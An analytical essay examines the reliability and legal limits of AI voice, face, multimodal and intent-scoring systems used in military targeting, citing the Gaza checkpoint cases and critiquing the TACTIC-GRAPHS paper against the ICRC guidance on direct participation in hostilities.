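Background noise makes it harder to identify a person by voice. *Audio Surveillance* (Crocco, Cristani and colleagues, 2014) explains that microphones have advantages over cameras because they work in the dark, can listen in every direction and pick up shouts and gunshots that are hard to see on video. But audio usually has a weaker signal relative to the noise than video does, especially when the microphone is far away, and voices overlap and echo. Software that suppresses the noise may also remove part of the voice.

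The stored sample may also differ from the new recording in ways that have nothing to do with the speaker. Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and mobile networks compress speech heavily. If the sample is a phone call and the new recording comes from a microphone on a wall, the program may score two clips of the same man as less alike than clips of two different men on the same kind of phone. A change of language can have a similar effect, because the man makes different sounds and the program may have been trained mainly on speakers of one language. An equal error rate measured on clean recordings in one language does not account for these differences, so the force needs a test on pairs of recordings that differ in the same ways.

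Synthetic speech can also cause errors, because a program may correctly find that a cloned voice resembles a listed man's voice while the man is somewhere else. An old recording played through a loudspeaker could cause the same error. Grother distinguishes two aims of attacks on face recognition, impersonating another person and avoiding a match with one's own record, and both apply to voices. A careful user would therefore run a separate check that the speech is live and genuine, and that check will have its own error rates.

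The best-known reported use of such a tool in war preceded the killing of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* attributes the account to three Israeli and American sources. Israeli intelligence at first could not find Biari, who was hiding in tunnels. Engineers in Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, then added AI to a technology that was about ten years old but that nobody had used in the field. Israel intercepted Biari's communications and used the audio tool to locate him.

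An airstrike on 31 October 2023 killed Biari and about 50 other Hamas fighters, according to Ynet. Human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths. A Hamas spokesman, Hazem Qassem, denied at the time that any senior commander had been there. If the sources are right, the tool found the man Israel was looking for, but the civilian deaths still raise questions of proportionality and precaution that better voice matching would not resolve.

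### Accent and origin

Software can also guess from a voice where the speaker comes from. This is classification rather than identification, because it only places the speaker in a group, such as speakers of a northern dialect. Grother similarly distinguishes face recognition, which is about who is in an image, from face analysis, which covers other facts such as age.

Even a correct guess about where a speaker grew up is weak evidence of his legal status, because fighters and civilians can come from the same place. Suppose that 90% of an armed group's fighters speak with a northern accent, and so do 60% of the civilians in the district. If one man in 100 is a fighter, hearing the accent raises the probability that a man is a fighter from 1% to about 1.5%. A different accent would not prove that he is a civilian either.

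A foreign accent is weak evidence that someone is a fighter, even where foreign fighters have joined a war. Traders, refugees, aid workers and journalists also come from abroad, and the children of migrants may speak like their parents. An accent classifier also makes more mistakes on people who have moved around or grown up with two dialects, and war produces many such people. Its output could help to choose an interpreter, but it is a poor reason for putting anyone on a list of suspects.

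### Face recognition at checkpoints in Gaza

Armies have used biometrics for years. Andersin cites US government figures showing that American forces used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people and to keep 92,000 out of military sites from 2008 to 2017. Ukraine has used face recognition to identify the dead on both sides.

In November 2023, the UN's humanitarian office reported apparent face scans of displaced people in Gaza, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. In March 2024, the New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, citing military officials and others, described an undisclosed, experimental programme of mass surveillance.

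Its main example is the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who walked through a military checkpoint on Gaza's central highway on 19 November 2023, carrying his three-year-old son. Within minutes, soldiers asked him to step out of the crowd. Half an hour later he heard his name, and soldiers blindfolded him and led him away for interrogation. Abu Toha told The New York Times that he had no ties to Hamas and did not know how the soldiers knew his full legal name. He also described mistreatment in custody. The Intercept (2024) reported that the army released him without charge. The army said in November 2023 that it had questioned him and other civilians because of intelligence about contacts with armed groups.

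News outlets explain the mistake differently. Israel Hayom (2024) writes that the system "mistakenly matched" Abu Toha's face to a list of wanted people, which would mean the program confused him with another man. The Lebanese outlet L'Orient Today blames loose criteria for stopping people and unreliable information from Palestinian sources. In that case, the program may have recognised him correctly, and the error was in what the list said about him. The soldiers knew his name, which fits the second explanation better, although they could have learned it in some other way. A more accurate program would have helped him only if the mistake was confusing him with someone else.

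The programme used software from the Israeli company Corsight and, reportedly, Google Photos, a consumer service that groups pictures by face. The reporter Sheera Frenkel told the American broadcaster GPB that Google did not know of this use until she asked about it. An Israeli official said that Google Photos worked better than the alternatives and had helped to make a "hit list" of people who allegedly took part in the attack of 7 October. If so, face matching helped to compile a list as well as to find people already on one. A false match while the list is being compiled puts the wrong person on it, and a camera may later match that person's face to the entry correctly.

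### What a match proves in law

Andersin finds no rule of IHL that directly prohibits face recognition in targeting, and agrees that it can help an attacker comply with the principle of distinction. Andersin also raises an argument, citing the lawyer William Boothby, that a force that has face recognition must use it to meet its duty to verify targets. But face recognition can at most establish who someone is, and Andersin concludes that humans must assess the person's legal status separately.

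The argument for a duty is more convincing for one-to-one comparison than for a watchlist search. If a commander already has good evidence that a man leads an armed unit, comparing the man on camera with a photograph of the suspected leader is a check on the planned attack, and a poor match is a reason to wait. A watchlist search scans everyone who passes without such evidence and produces new suspects, most of whom may be false matches. Andersin likewise expects the technology to be more useful against known individuals than in major combat operations or crowded areas, where angles and shadows make false matches likely. An Israeli official told the Times that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

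Andersin also relies on Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. On Andersin's reading, this duty may require developers to train programs on faces like those the cameras will film, and forces to keep their biometric data accurate before and during operations. Andersin accepts that the scope of the duty is unsettled. The NIST figures on differences between groups support the point about training better than the study Andersin cites for it, *Gender Shades*, which tested programs that guess a person's sex, not programs that recognise individuals.

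The article's case study links face recognition to Lavender, a system that reportedly rated people in Gaza as suspected militants, but this link is conjecture. The article's legal point about identity and status does not depend on it.

Even a perfect matching program is limited by the quality of its list. Suppose that 99 in 100 matches are correct and 90 in 100 list entries are true, and that the two kinds of error are independent. About 89 in 100 flags would then correctly identify a man whose entry is true. Perfect matching would raise this only to 90, while perfect entries would raise it to 99. An entry may be false because an informer lied or because an analyst attached the right photograph to a namesake's file. The match score doesn't reflect these errors, so a commander who sees "99% match" on a screen also needs to see who made the entry, when and on what evidence.

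An entry can also be accurate but out of date. Suppose the man near the checkpoint is a shopkeeper who fired on the post in March, and a camera recognises him in June. Both the match and the entry are correct. But if he has joined no armed group and is not taking part in an attack now, he is a civilian who has regained his protection from attack. The soldiers might have grounds to detain him, but they may not attack him for what he did in March.

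## Combining video and audio into a threat score

At the checkpoint, one program may label the object in the man's hands a rifle while another classes the shouting voice as agitated. Further software can merge these outputs into a single number, a process engineers call fusion, and that number may be the first thing the commander sees. Fusion can improve accuracy because each sensor can work in conditions that impair the other, such as darkness for the camera or traffic noise for the microphone, but it can also make several weak signs look like strong evidence.

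### Early and late fusion

Crocco and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a system can combine the output of its sensors: raw data, features and decisions. Features are numbers that software computes from a recording, such as the pitch of a voice. Hardly anyone combines raw sound with raw video, because the two signals are so different.

Early fusion combines the video and audio data before classifying them. If software summarises each second of video as 500 numbers and each second of sound as 100, early fusion puts them in one list of 600, and a single network learns from that list. The network can learn to distinguish an arm raised just after a bang from an arm raised in silence if the training data contain enough examples of both.

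Late fusion gives each channel its own classifier and combines only the results. For example, averaging a score of 0.9 from the video and 0.3 from the sound would give 0.6. *UL-DD* (2025), a dataset for detecting drowsiness, also describes intermediate fusion, which processes each channel separately at first and joins them before the final classification. These terms are not always used the same way. Ali, Khan and colleagues (2025) call their method in *AVAR-Net* early fusion, although it joins the sound and the video only after two networks have processed them.

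Early fusion can find relationships between channels that late fusion misses. According to *G2D* (2025), late fusion works better when a channel is missing. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) adds that late fusion lets people inspect each channel's result. This matters for target verification because a commander who sees only a combined score of 0.6 cannot tell that one channel scored 0.9 and the other 0.3. Late fusion may be only slightly less accurate. In Ali and colleagues' tests, early fusion classified 89.3% of clips correctly on one dataset and 76.7% on another, compared with 88.2% and 75.1% for late fusion.

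Combining channels helps most when their errors differ. *Multimodal EEG-IMU Fusion for Motor Assessment* (2026) combined brain signals with motion-sensor data to recognise physical exercises. Errors from the two channels mostly involved different exercises, and combining the channels raised accuracy on the hardest exercise from about 87% to 96.8%.

Adding a channel can also worsen a network's performance. *Partitioner Guided Modal Learning Framework* (2025) cites earlier findings that the best single-channel network often outperforms the combined one, and that channels compete during training, so the network relies on only some of them. When Ali and colleagues added sound to video, one of the six networks they compared fell from 54.8% to 50.1% on their own dataset.

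### How TACTIC-GRAPHS works

Meng (2025), in *A Tactical Behaviour Recognition Framework Based on Causal Multimodal Reasoning*, proposes a system called TACTIC-GRAPHS that would turn poor surveillance footage with sound into a threat score. The design covers most of the steps between camera and commander, including image clean-up and accent classification. It has eight main inputs:

| Input | Range or examples | Source |
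|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the software has found a weapon's grip | 0 to 1 | Video |
| Deviation of the muzzle angle | −30° to +30° | Video |
| Pose | Standing, lifting, opening a bag | Video |
| Speed of movement | 0.1 to 1.0 | Video |
| Speech rate | 50 to 200 words per minute | Sound |
| Pitch variance | 0 to 1.5 | Sound |
| Similarity to a regional accent | 0 to 1 | Sound |
| Delay between events | Up to 300 milliseconds either way | Both |

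The system treats these inputs as nodes in a graph, with links between nodes that may affect each other. A graph attention network, a standard type of neural network, then updates each node i from its neighbours j:

h′ᵢ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ )

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers that describes neighbour j, W is a matrix of values learned in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The attention weight αᵢⱼ sets how much neighbour j contributes:

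αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), where eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( aᵀ[W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] )

The symbol ‖ joins two lists end to end, and a is another learned list of values. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The division makes the neighbours' weights add up to 1. If a pose node's two neighbours are a grip node with a raw value e of 2 and a voice node with a raw value of 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, respectively.

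The network has three outputs: a threat score from 0 to 1, a mission type such as deployment or concealment, and an "intent confidence" from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula is specific to threats. What the network can recognise depends on its training examples and the labels people gave them.

Meng writes that attention lets the model focus on the "most dangerous combinations of features", but publishes no learned weights, so readers cannot tell how much accent affects the score. Accent is weak evidence of legal status, but if it has any effect, two men who do the same thing with the same object could get different scores because they grew up in different places.

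### The reported accuracy

Meng reports an accuracy of 89.3% and says that the system recognises more than 85% of complete threat chains, such as a man holding a weapon, hearing a command and then acting. But the paper is inconsistent about what these numbers measure. The abstract and methods chapter give 89.3% as the accuracy of temporal alignment, which means matching sounds and images in time, while the results chapter gives it as the accuracy of recognising threatening behaviour. The difference matters because a system could match sounds to images correctly and still misjudge whether someone is a threat.

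Meng also gives 85% as the accuracy of threat recognition in one passage and of individual nodes in another. Meng uses a third number, 14.7, for the gain over older methods in overall performance, in recognising chains and in a "structural score", and credits the same gain to the handgun detector by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues.

The test dataset is simulated. Meng does not report how many clips it contains, what share of them contain a threat, or the false positive rate, so even a consistent accuracy figure would mean little. If 89.3% of the clips contained a threat, a program that always answered "threat" would be 89.3% accurate.

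The claims about image clean-up also conflict. One passage gives an average improvement of 1.5 decibels in PSNR, a measure of pixel error, and another gives 8.5. The first would cut the mean squared error by about 29% and the second by about 86%. A third passage says that PSNR rose to more than 28.1 decibels on images from the real clip, but PSNR is calculated against a sharp original, which doesn't exist for a clip that was blurred from the start.

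### The 32-second clip

The paper's only worked example is a real 32-second video showing a rifle and an air pistol with a carrying bag. Meng concludes that this was probably training equipment. But the paper gives no threat score for the clip, so readers cannot check whether the system's main output agrees with that conclusion.

Some of the evidence may come from an image generator, which Meng used to fill in details hidden by blur or obstruction. The written instruction to the generator named two rifle models, and the paper identifies the rifle in its images as one of them. Readers cannot tell whether that identification came from the footage or the instruction.

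The frame used to conclude that somebody filmed indoors under white light is also puzzling. Its average brightness is 124.7 on a scale from 0 to 255, while the paper's second-by-second measurements of the clip range from about 33 to 60. Its resolution differs from the clip's. It may be an enhanced or generated image, in which case its brightness is weak evidence of how the room was lit.

The system places the speaker in Bangkok, with a probability of 64.2% in one passage and 78.2% in another, although the speech is standard Mandarin. Meng does not treat this result as final and asks for other evidence, such as the file's metadata. This caution is justified because a classifier of this type divides 100% of the probability among the regions in its reference data, so some region comes first even if the speaker's own is missing.

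One of the accent inputs is also ambiguous, because it is named as a distance but described as a similarity. The clip's value of 0.18 would mean a close match if the input is a distance and a poor match if it is a similarity.

The most serious problem for fusion is that the voice may not belong to the scene. Meng finds signs that the sound and pictures are out of step, and that the speech may be a recording played in the room. If so, the speaker may never have been near the weapons, and a system that fused the sound and pictures could score one man's voice and another man's rifle as if they belonged to the same person.

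### Attention, time order and causes

Meng presents the links in the graph as causal, so the system could indicate that a shouted command led a man to raise his weapon. A commander would take that as evidence that someone gave an order and the man obeyed it, but neither the attention weights nor the sequence of events can establish this.

An attention weight describes a step in the network's calculation. Because the weights must add up to 1, the network gives neighbours some weight even when none is relevant. Researchers dispute whether the weights explain the network's output. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) recounts a finding by Jain and Wallace that different weights can produce the same prediction, and a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter that whether weights explain a prediction depends on how one tests it. *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse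 Graph Structures* (2023) describes an experiment in which models stayed competitive after constant weights replaced the learned ones.

Measuring what attention contributes requires a comparison. *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network* (2023) gives all neighbours equal weight and measures how the prediction changes. This helps show what caused the prediction, but not why the man moved. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports a similar criticism for industrial control systems, that weights learned purely from data do not necessarily match the true causal relationships between machines.

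Time order does not prove causation either. If the man near the checkpoint shouts and then lifts the long object, he may be reacting both times to a lorry that is about to hit his son. The order may also be uncertain. Meng reports an average delay of 184 milliseconds between changes in speech rhythm and movement, but the frames listed for the clip are one second apart, which is too far apart to show which of two events came first when the delay is that short.

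Meng adds a mathematical test for a "main causal path". It represents each variable i by a vector Zᵢ and calculates the product Πᵢⱼ = Zᵢ · Zⱼ for each pair. The path's score is then

δᵢⱼ = Πᵢⱼ / Σₖ Πᵢₖ Πₖⱼ

where k runs over the other variables. Swapping i and j changes nothing, because Zᵢ · Zⱼ equals Zⱼ · Zᵢ. The test therefore gives "the shout caused the movement" exactly the same score as "the movement caused the shout", and it cannot identify a cause.

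### Better-tested systems

Other recent work shows more reliably what sound adds to video. *AViS-Mamba* (Senadeera, Kollias and Slabaugh, 2026) classifies clips as violent or non-violent. The researchers kept clips from the same source video together when dividing the data, and repeated their tests with five random starting points. *Can We Anticipate Violence?* (Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues, 2026) classifies up to four seconds of footage from before an incident as normal or risky.

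| Test | Best with sound only | Best with images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senadeera and colleagues, first dataset | 72.8% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| Senadeera and colleagues, second dataset | 62.6% | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| Ali and colleagues, own dataset | 72.1% | 77.5% | 89.3% |
| Ali and colleagues, public dataset | 62.4% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Penchala and colleagues | 67.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% |

In all five tests, the best combined system was more accurate than the best single-channel system. The size of the gain is less certain. Ali and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.3% in their abstract and results table but 82.4% in one passage of the text. Penchala and colleagues had only 91 test clips, and their best combined system classified just two more of them correctly than the best image-only system.

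Senadeera and colleagues also show individual clips in which audio helped or hurt classification. In one violent clip, officers enter a scene and no decisive contact is visible, but repeated gunshots on the soundtrack lead to the correct classification. In another, a visible push makes someone fall. The video alone was enough to classify that clip correctly, but background noise changed the combined result to "non-violent". Ali and colleagues likewise attribute some of their errors to crowd noise, which probably led their system to mistake abuse for a brawl.

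Performance fell sharply on unfamiliar data. When Senadeera and colleagues trained their system on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other, its accuracy was 69.6% and 61.2%. A program that always answered "non-violent" would have scored about 57% and 55%.

Penchala and colleagues' system comes closest to producing a threat score, though they say they do not aim to infer hidden intent. It flagged 59 of the 62 risky clips and five of the 29 normal ones (calculated from its precision and recall). That is a false positive rate of 17%, but with so few clips the true rate could plausibly be about 6% to 36%. The normal clips were also easy cases, because the labelling rules required calm people and no shouting, so the test did not include anyone like the farmer who carries a pipe and calls loudly to his son.

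### Rare targets

As in a watchlist search, even a much better system would produce mostly false alarms if targets were rare. Bayes' rule, which also gave the odds between a rifle and a pipe, shows why:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that someone is a target divided by the probability that he is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if he is a target divided by the probability of seeing it if he is not.

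Suppose that 100,000 people include 500 targets, a base rate of 0.5%. A system that flags 95% of the targets and 2% of everyone else will flag 475 targets and 1,990 other people, so only about 19% of its flags are right. The rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 199 by the likelihood ratio of 95/2, or 47.5, gives odds of 47.5 to 199, or a probability of about 19%.

This system is 98% accurate because it correctly ignores most of the 99,500 people who are not targets. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.5% accurate. To make nine out of ten flags correct without missing more targets, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%.

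The base rate, meaning the share of people who are targets, matters as much as the system's accuracy. If one person in ten were a target, 84% of the flags would be right, but if one in a thousand were, fewer than 5% would be. A force seldom knows the base rate for a town or a road, and the rate can change overnight when a unit arrives or leaves. With the error rates that Penchala and colleagues measured, a flag would raise the probability that a person is a target from 0.5% to just under 3%.

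### Several cues from one frame

More cues can overcome a low base rate, but only if they bring new information. Suppose a weapon detector, a posture classifier and a program that rates whole scenes all flag the same man, and each flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the three flags are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,000. The odds rise from 1:199 to 1,000:199, and the probability rises from 0.5% to about 83%.

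The flags are independent if one does not make another more likely, either among targets or among everyone else. If all three programs instead used the same blurred frame, in which a pipe would look like a rifle, and the second and third flags only repeated the first, the three together would have a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability would then rise only to about 5%, although the screen would show the same three warnings as it would for independent flags.

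Real cues usually fall in between. The general rule is to multiply the first cue's likelihood ratio by the second cue's ratio given the first, then by the third cue's ratio given the first two. If the second and third cues each had a conditional ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 40 and the probability about 17%.

TACTIC-GRAPHS is exposed to this problem because its eight inputs come from one camera and one microphone. Grip confidence, muzzle angle and pose all depend on the same cleaned-up frames, so a false grip introduced by the clean-up software could affect all three. A network trained on the inputs together can learn that they overlap, unlike a program that simply multiplies likelihood ratios. But it learns this from its training data, and a simulated dataset may not reproduce how dust or compression spoils several cues at once.

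### Why 0.8 need not mean 80%

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). To check this, testers collect the predictions that scored about 0.8 and count how many were correct.

Some scores are not probabilities. Meng defines the threat score as a measure of "intensity", and an intensity of 0.8 cannot be compared with an observed frequency. The score might rank one scene above another without giving the probability that the man in either scene is dangerous.

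Scores that are meant as probabilities can be too high or too low. Older image classifiers were often overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found that some newer ones are underconfident on familiar images. One of these newer classifiers was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities, reduced the gap to 1.6 points.

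A correct score can also become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose that half the people in the training and test data were targets, and that 80% of those who scored 0.8 were targets. A score of 0.8 then raises the odds that someone is a target from even to 4 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If the same system scans a crowd in which 0.5% are targets, and nothing else has changed, a person who scores 0.8 has about a 2% probability of being a target.

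The cameras, weather, language and local clothing usually change too. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that calibration can get worse in a new setting even where accuracy partly holds up. Correcting the scores beforehand may not help. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, newer models handled distorted images better than older ones, but under severe distortion the corrections could make calibration worse. For one model, temperature scaling added 3.4 percentage points to the error at the highest level of distortion.

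An average can also hide differences between places. Suppose three-quarters of the people who score 0.8 live in a district where 90% of those with that score are targets, and the rest live in one where 50% are. The score is calibrated overall, since 80% of the whole group are targets, but it is far too high for people in the second district.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If one in 200 people in the crowd were a target, a program that gave everyone a score of 0.005 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish targets from anyone else. To check calibration, a force also needs to know who was a target, and it may never learn this about a man who walked away or one it killed.

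### Missing sound or images

In surveillance data, the video or the audio is often unusable. Senadeera and colleagues removed 19% of the clips from one dataset and 15% from the other because they had no sound, were nearly silent, or had audio that was mostly dubbed or unrelated to the scene. Their main results therefore show how the system performs under favourable conditions.

They also tested it on all 661 test clips from the second dataset, including those with bad sound. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 75.7% to 75.2%. But the system became worse at recognising violence, which the overall accuracy does not show. The F1 score for violent clips, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.8 to 65.3, while the score for non-violent clips rose.

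The effect of a missing channel depends on how the developers handle it. If they fill the gap with zeros, the network may treat the zeros as real measurements. In TACTIC-GRAPHS, for example, a pitch variance of zero is within the normal range and would mean a completely steady voice. If the developers remove the voice nodes instead, the attention weights of the remaining neighbours still add up to 1, and the system can produce a threat score that looks as complete as one based on every channel.

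Sound is more likely to be missing when a person is far away, which is also when the picture is worst. A commander who sees only the final score cannot tell when it rests on a few poor frames, so the screen needs to show which channels contributed to the score and how good they were.

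## Inferring intent from behaviour and speech

An intent score may rest on any of several different estimates. Software can predict where a man near a checkpoint will walk next, recognise that he is running or digging, infer anger from his face or voice, or infer that he intends to attack the post. Video can soon confirm whether he walked to the gate or dug a hole, but it cannot directly show his emotions or purpose. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack him often depends on the purpose of what he is doing.

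### Movement and activity

Software can use a person's speed and direction to predict when they will reach a place. A man walking at 1.4 metres per second towards a gate 70 metres away, for example, will reach it in 50 seconds if he keeps going. Software can improve on this prediction by learning how people usually move in an area, and it can flag those who move differently. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a paper from the German military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes such software for guarding a camp. But in a war, unusual movement is a poor sign of hostility, because shelling or a new checkpoint can change everyone's routes at once.

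Engineers have long tried to score hostility from movement. *Hostile Intent Enumeration using Soft Computing Techniques* (Biswas and Nene, 2014) describes a patented method that uses a suspect's distance from a possible target and an index of inefficient movement. The index divides the distance he has travelled since entering a zone by his straight-line distance from the entry point. Someone studying the target's defences and someone looking for a lost goat would both have an index of 1.5 if they walked 300 metres and ended up 200 metres from where they entered.

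Biswas and Nene propose a neural network, but report no test results. Their design retrains the network only after it has failed to flag an object that then does something hostile. False alarms never lead to retraining, so the network would probably flag more and more objects over time. They also define hostility as the probability that an object will act against the observer's interests, which would cover a smuggler or a protester as well as a fighter.

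Recognising an activity is easier to test, because people can watch the same film and check the label. But accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar footage, as it did for Senadeera and colleagues' violence detector. Even a correct label doesn't explain why someone is doing the activity, since "digging" describes both a farmer clearing a ditch and a man burying a bomb.

### Emotion in faces

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, also reported what they felt. Human raters and a neural network described each facial reaction, and a statistical model used the descriptions to predict the average emotions each video evoked.

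With one recording per video, the predictions' correlation with the reported emotions was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan (1 would be perfect). When the researchers averaged many viewers' expressions, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal from an audience's faces, but soldiers at a checkpoint have to judge one man. Even the low correlations are with what viewers felt on average, not with what the person in the recording felt.

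The test conditions also made the model's task easier. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in pilot tests said they had suppressed their reactions. A man facing armed soldiers has stronger reasons than they did to hide what he feels.

A model trained on data from the United States or Japan did worse in the other country, mainly because many expressions were weaker in Japan. Predictions improved greatly once the researchers adjusted for the usual intensity of expressions in each country. This suggests facial movements have much in common across cultures, although the Japanese sample had only 61 people. But the adjustment requires knowing which group's norm applies to a face, and a crowd in a war zone may contain several groups. Some of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition software.

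Many earlier claims that people can recognise emotions rest on posed photographs. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, found that two-thirds of face-perception studies from 2000 to 2020 took their images from just four sources, which mostly showed posed expressions. An actor posing anger may not be angry, so a viewer who answers "anger" is agreeing with other viewers, not detecting a feeling. Software trained on such answers learns to reproduce viewers' judgements. Dawel and colleagues call the link between felt emotion and facial expression weak and variable, since people may smile to hide anger. Researchers still dispute its strength in rival meta-analyses.

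Onlookers also disagree with one another. *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions* cites evidence that healthy adults vary widely in how they interpret the same expressions. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* recounts studies of indigenous groups in which people described expressions in their own words. Across cultures, they agreed on how pleasant and how intense the feeling was, but not on which emotion it was. The paper itself found that patterns spread across the face are linked to specific emotions and cannot be reduced to pleasantness and intensity, so sensitive cameras may pick up more than people do. But even perfect recognition of fear would do little to identify an attacker at a checkpoint, where a shopkeeper may be just as frightened.

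### Emotion in voices

Culture also affects how people express emotion through prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech). *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, cites an analysis of more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech. In that analysis, the relationship between sound and intended emotion depended substantially on the speaker's country and language.

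Listeners often recognise emotions more accurately in voices from their own culture or a nearby one. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners in Poland and the United Kingdom were about 6% more accurate than listeners in India and Hong Kong. But when *Speak or shout?* compared Chinese and Arabic listeners, only the Chinese group was better at recognising emotions in its own language. These experiments tested people, but software trained mainly on one group's speech could make similar mistakes.

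Pitch is an especially doubtful clue to emotion in a language such as Mandarin, which uses pitch to distinguish words. *Cross-regional cultural recognition of adolescent voice emotion* cites studies suggesting that this limits how much pitch can also express emotion. TACTIC-GRAPHS uses pitch variance as an input, so a person's language could affect their threat score.

Language models that interpret words and scenes have a related weakness. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 10,962 items in seven languages, built from situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. Models that kept consistently to a language did not necessarily match its speakers' emotional responses. The test did not involve reading live faces, and newer models may do better, but a system that adds context to a video clip would need to know how emotional responses differ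 between cultures.

### Purpose in the law of targeting

The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the 2009 guidance by Melzer, sets three conditions for direct participation: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. These rules do not depend on what a civilian feels.

An act can reach the threshold of harm without any use of force. The experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building to show the attackers that troops had taken cover there. Passing on such information can meet the threshold if it matters to a particular attack. Refusing to act as a scout does not meet it, whatever the reason.

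Causation is direct only if the act causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of an operation that does. Planting a bomb meets this test, but on the ICRC's reading assembling one in a workshop does not, although the experts were divided over makers of improvised bombs. Direct participation does not depend on distance from the fighting. A civilian who operates an armed drone from far away is participating directly, while one who cooks for soldiers at the front is not.

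Belligerent nexus, the link between the act and the war, depends on the objective purpose of the act rather than the person's state of mind. A civilian can therefore lose protection even if fighters forced him to take part and he wishes the enemy no harm. A driver who does not know that his lorry contains a bomb, however, keeps his protection. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a person's motives during an operation. The ICRC instead asks whether the conduct, in the circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to support one side by harming the other.

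Purpose and motive can still be hard to separate. For example, stealing military equipment for private use lacks a belligerent nexus, so a thief's protection may depend on whom he is stealing for. The guidance requires the attacker to rely on objectively verifiable facts, which might include where the thief takes the equipment.

"Hostile intent" differs from direct participation in hostilities and comes from rules of engagement, a state's orders to its forces on when they may use force. These rules can be stricter than IHL for political reasons, and they can also cover self-defence against violence that is not part of the war, such as an armed robbery. The experts considered it unhelpful or even dangerous to define direct participation by hostile intent. A system's report of "hostile intent: 0.9" therefore does not establish whether a civilian has lost protection.

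Surrender is the main case in which a person's own intention matters in targeting law, but Article 41 requires him to express it clearly. If he has shown no sign of surrender, soldiers do not have to work out whether he privately wants to give up.

### Criticism of the guidance

Krebsbach objects that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and defines direct participation too narrowly. The ICRC answers that a looser standard, such as "materially facilitating harm", would cover the entire war effort and expose large parts of the population to attack.

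Another dispute concerns the "revolving door", by which a civilian loses protection during each hostile act and regains it afterwards. The ICRC accepts that this rule makes it harder for armed forces to respond, but defends it because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. The rule does not apply to members of armed groups who have a continuous combat function, since they would otherwise regain protection between attacks.

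The ICRC also argues that even repeated participation does not allow a reliable prediction of what a civilian will do next, which directly challenges any intent score based on a person's record. A better forecast would not solve the legal problem, because the rule covers a specific hostile act and the preparations that form part of it, and a man who is likely to attack next week may not have begun either one.

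Some of the experts worried instead that the guidance allows too much. It lets soldiers attack a civilian returning from a hostile act, which these experts feared invites arbitrary and unnecessary killing. Under the guidance, the return ends once he has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and resuming other activities.

### What an intent score can inform

Software can contribute facts to each of these legal questions, but the facts leave something for a person to judge.

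| Legal question | What software could contribute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | He is aiming a weapon or placing an object in the road | Whether the act is likely to cause the required harm |
| Direct causation | His movements coincide with those of an ambush party | Whether he is part of the ambush |
| Belligerent nexus | Facts about the act and its surroundings | Whether its purpose is to help one side by harming the other |
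| Hostile intent under rules of engagement | A vehicle is approaching fast and ignoring signals | Whether an attack is imminent and force is necessary |
| Surrender | His hands are up, or his words offer surrender | Whether he is clearly expressing an intention to surrender |

A thermal camera might show a man digging beside a road at night. He is directly participating in hostilities if he is planting a bomb to hit an army convoy, but not if he is repairing an irrigation channel. He could also be digging up a mine. On the ICRC's reading, clearing the other side's mines can reach the threshold of harm, so he would be participating if he were opening a route for fighters, but not if he only wanted to plough his field. Seeing him lower a shell into the hole and run a wire from it would help to distinguish these cases, but greater confidence that he is digging, say 99% rather than 80%, would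 not.

Running away from an air strike does not show whether a man is a lawful target. A civilian who has just fired on troops may still be attacked as he withdraws because of what he has done, and a fighter may be attacked, whether he runs or walks, because of his role in the armed group. Civilians who have taken no part in the fighting also run from explosions. A system that treats running as a sign of hostility would therefore use survivors' reactions to the attacker's own strike as evidence against them.

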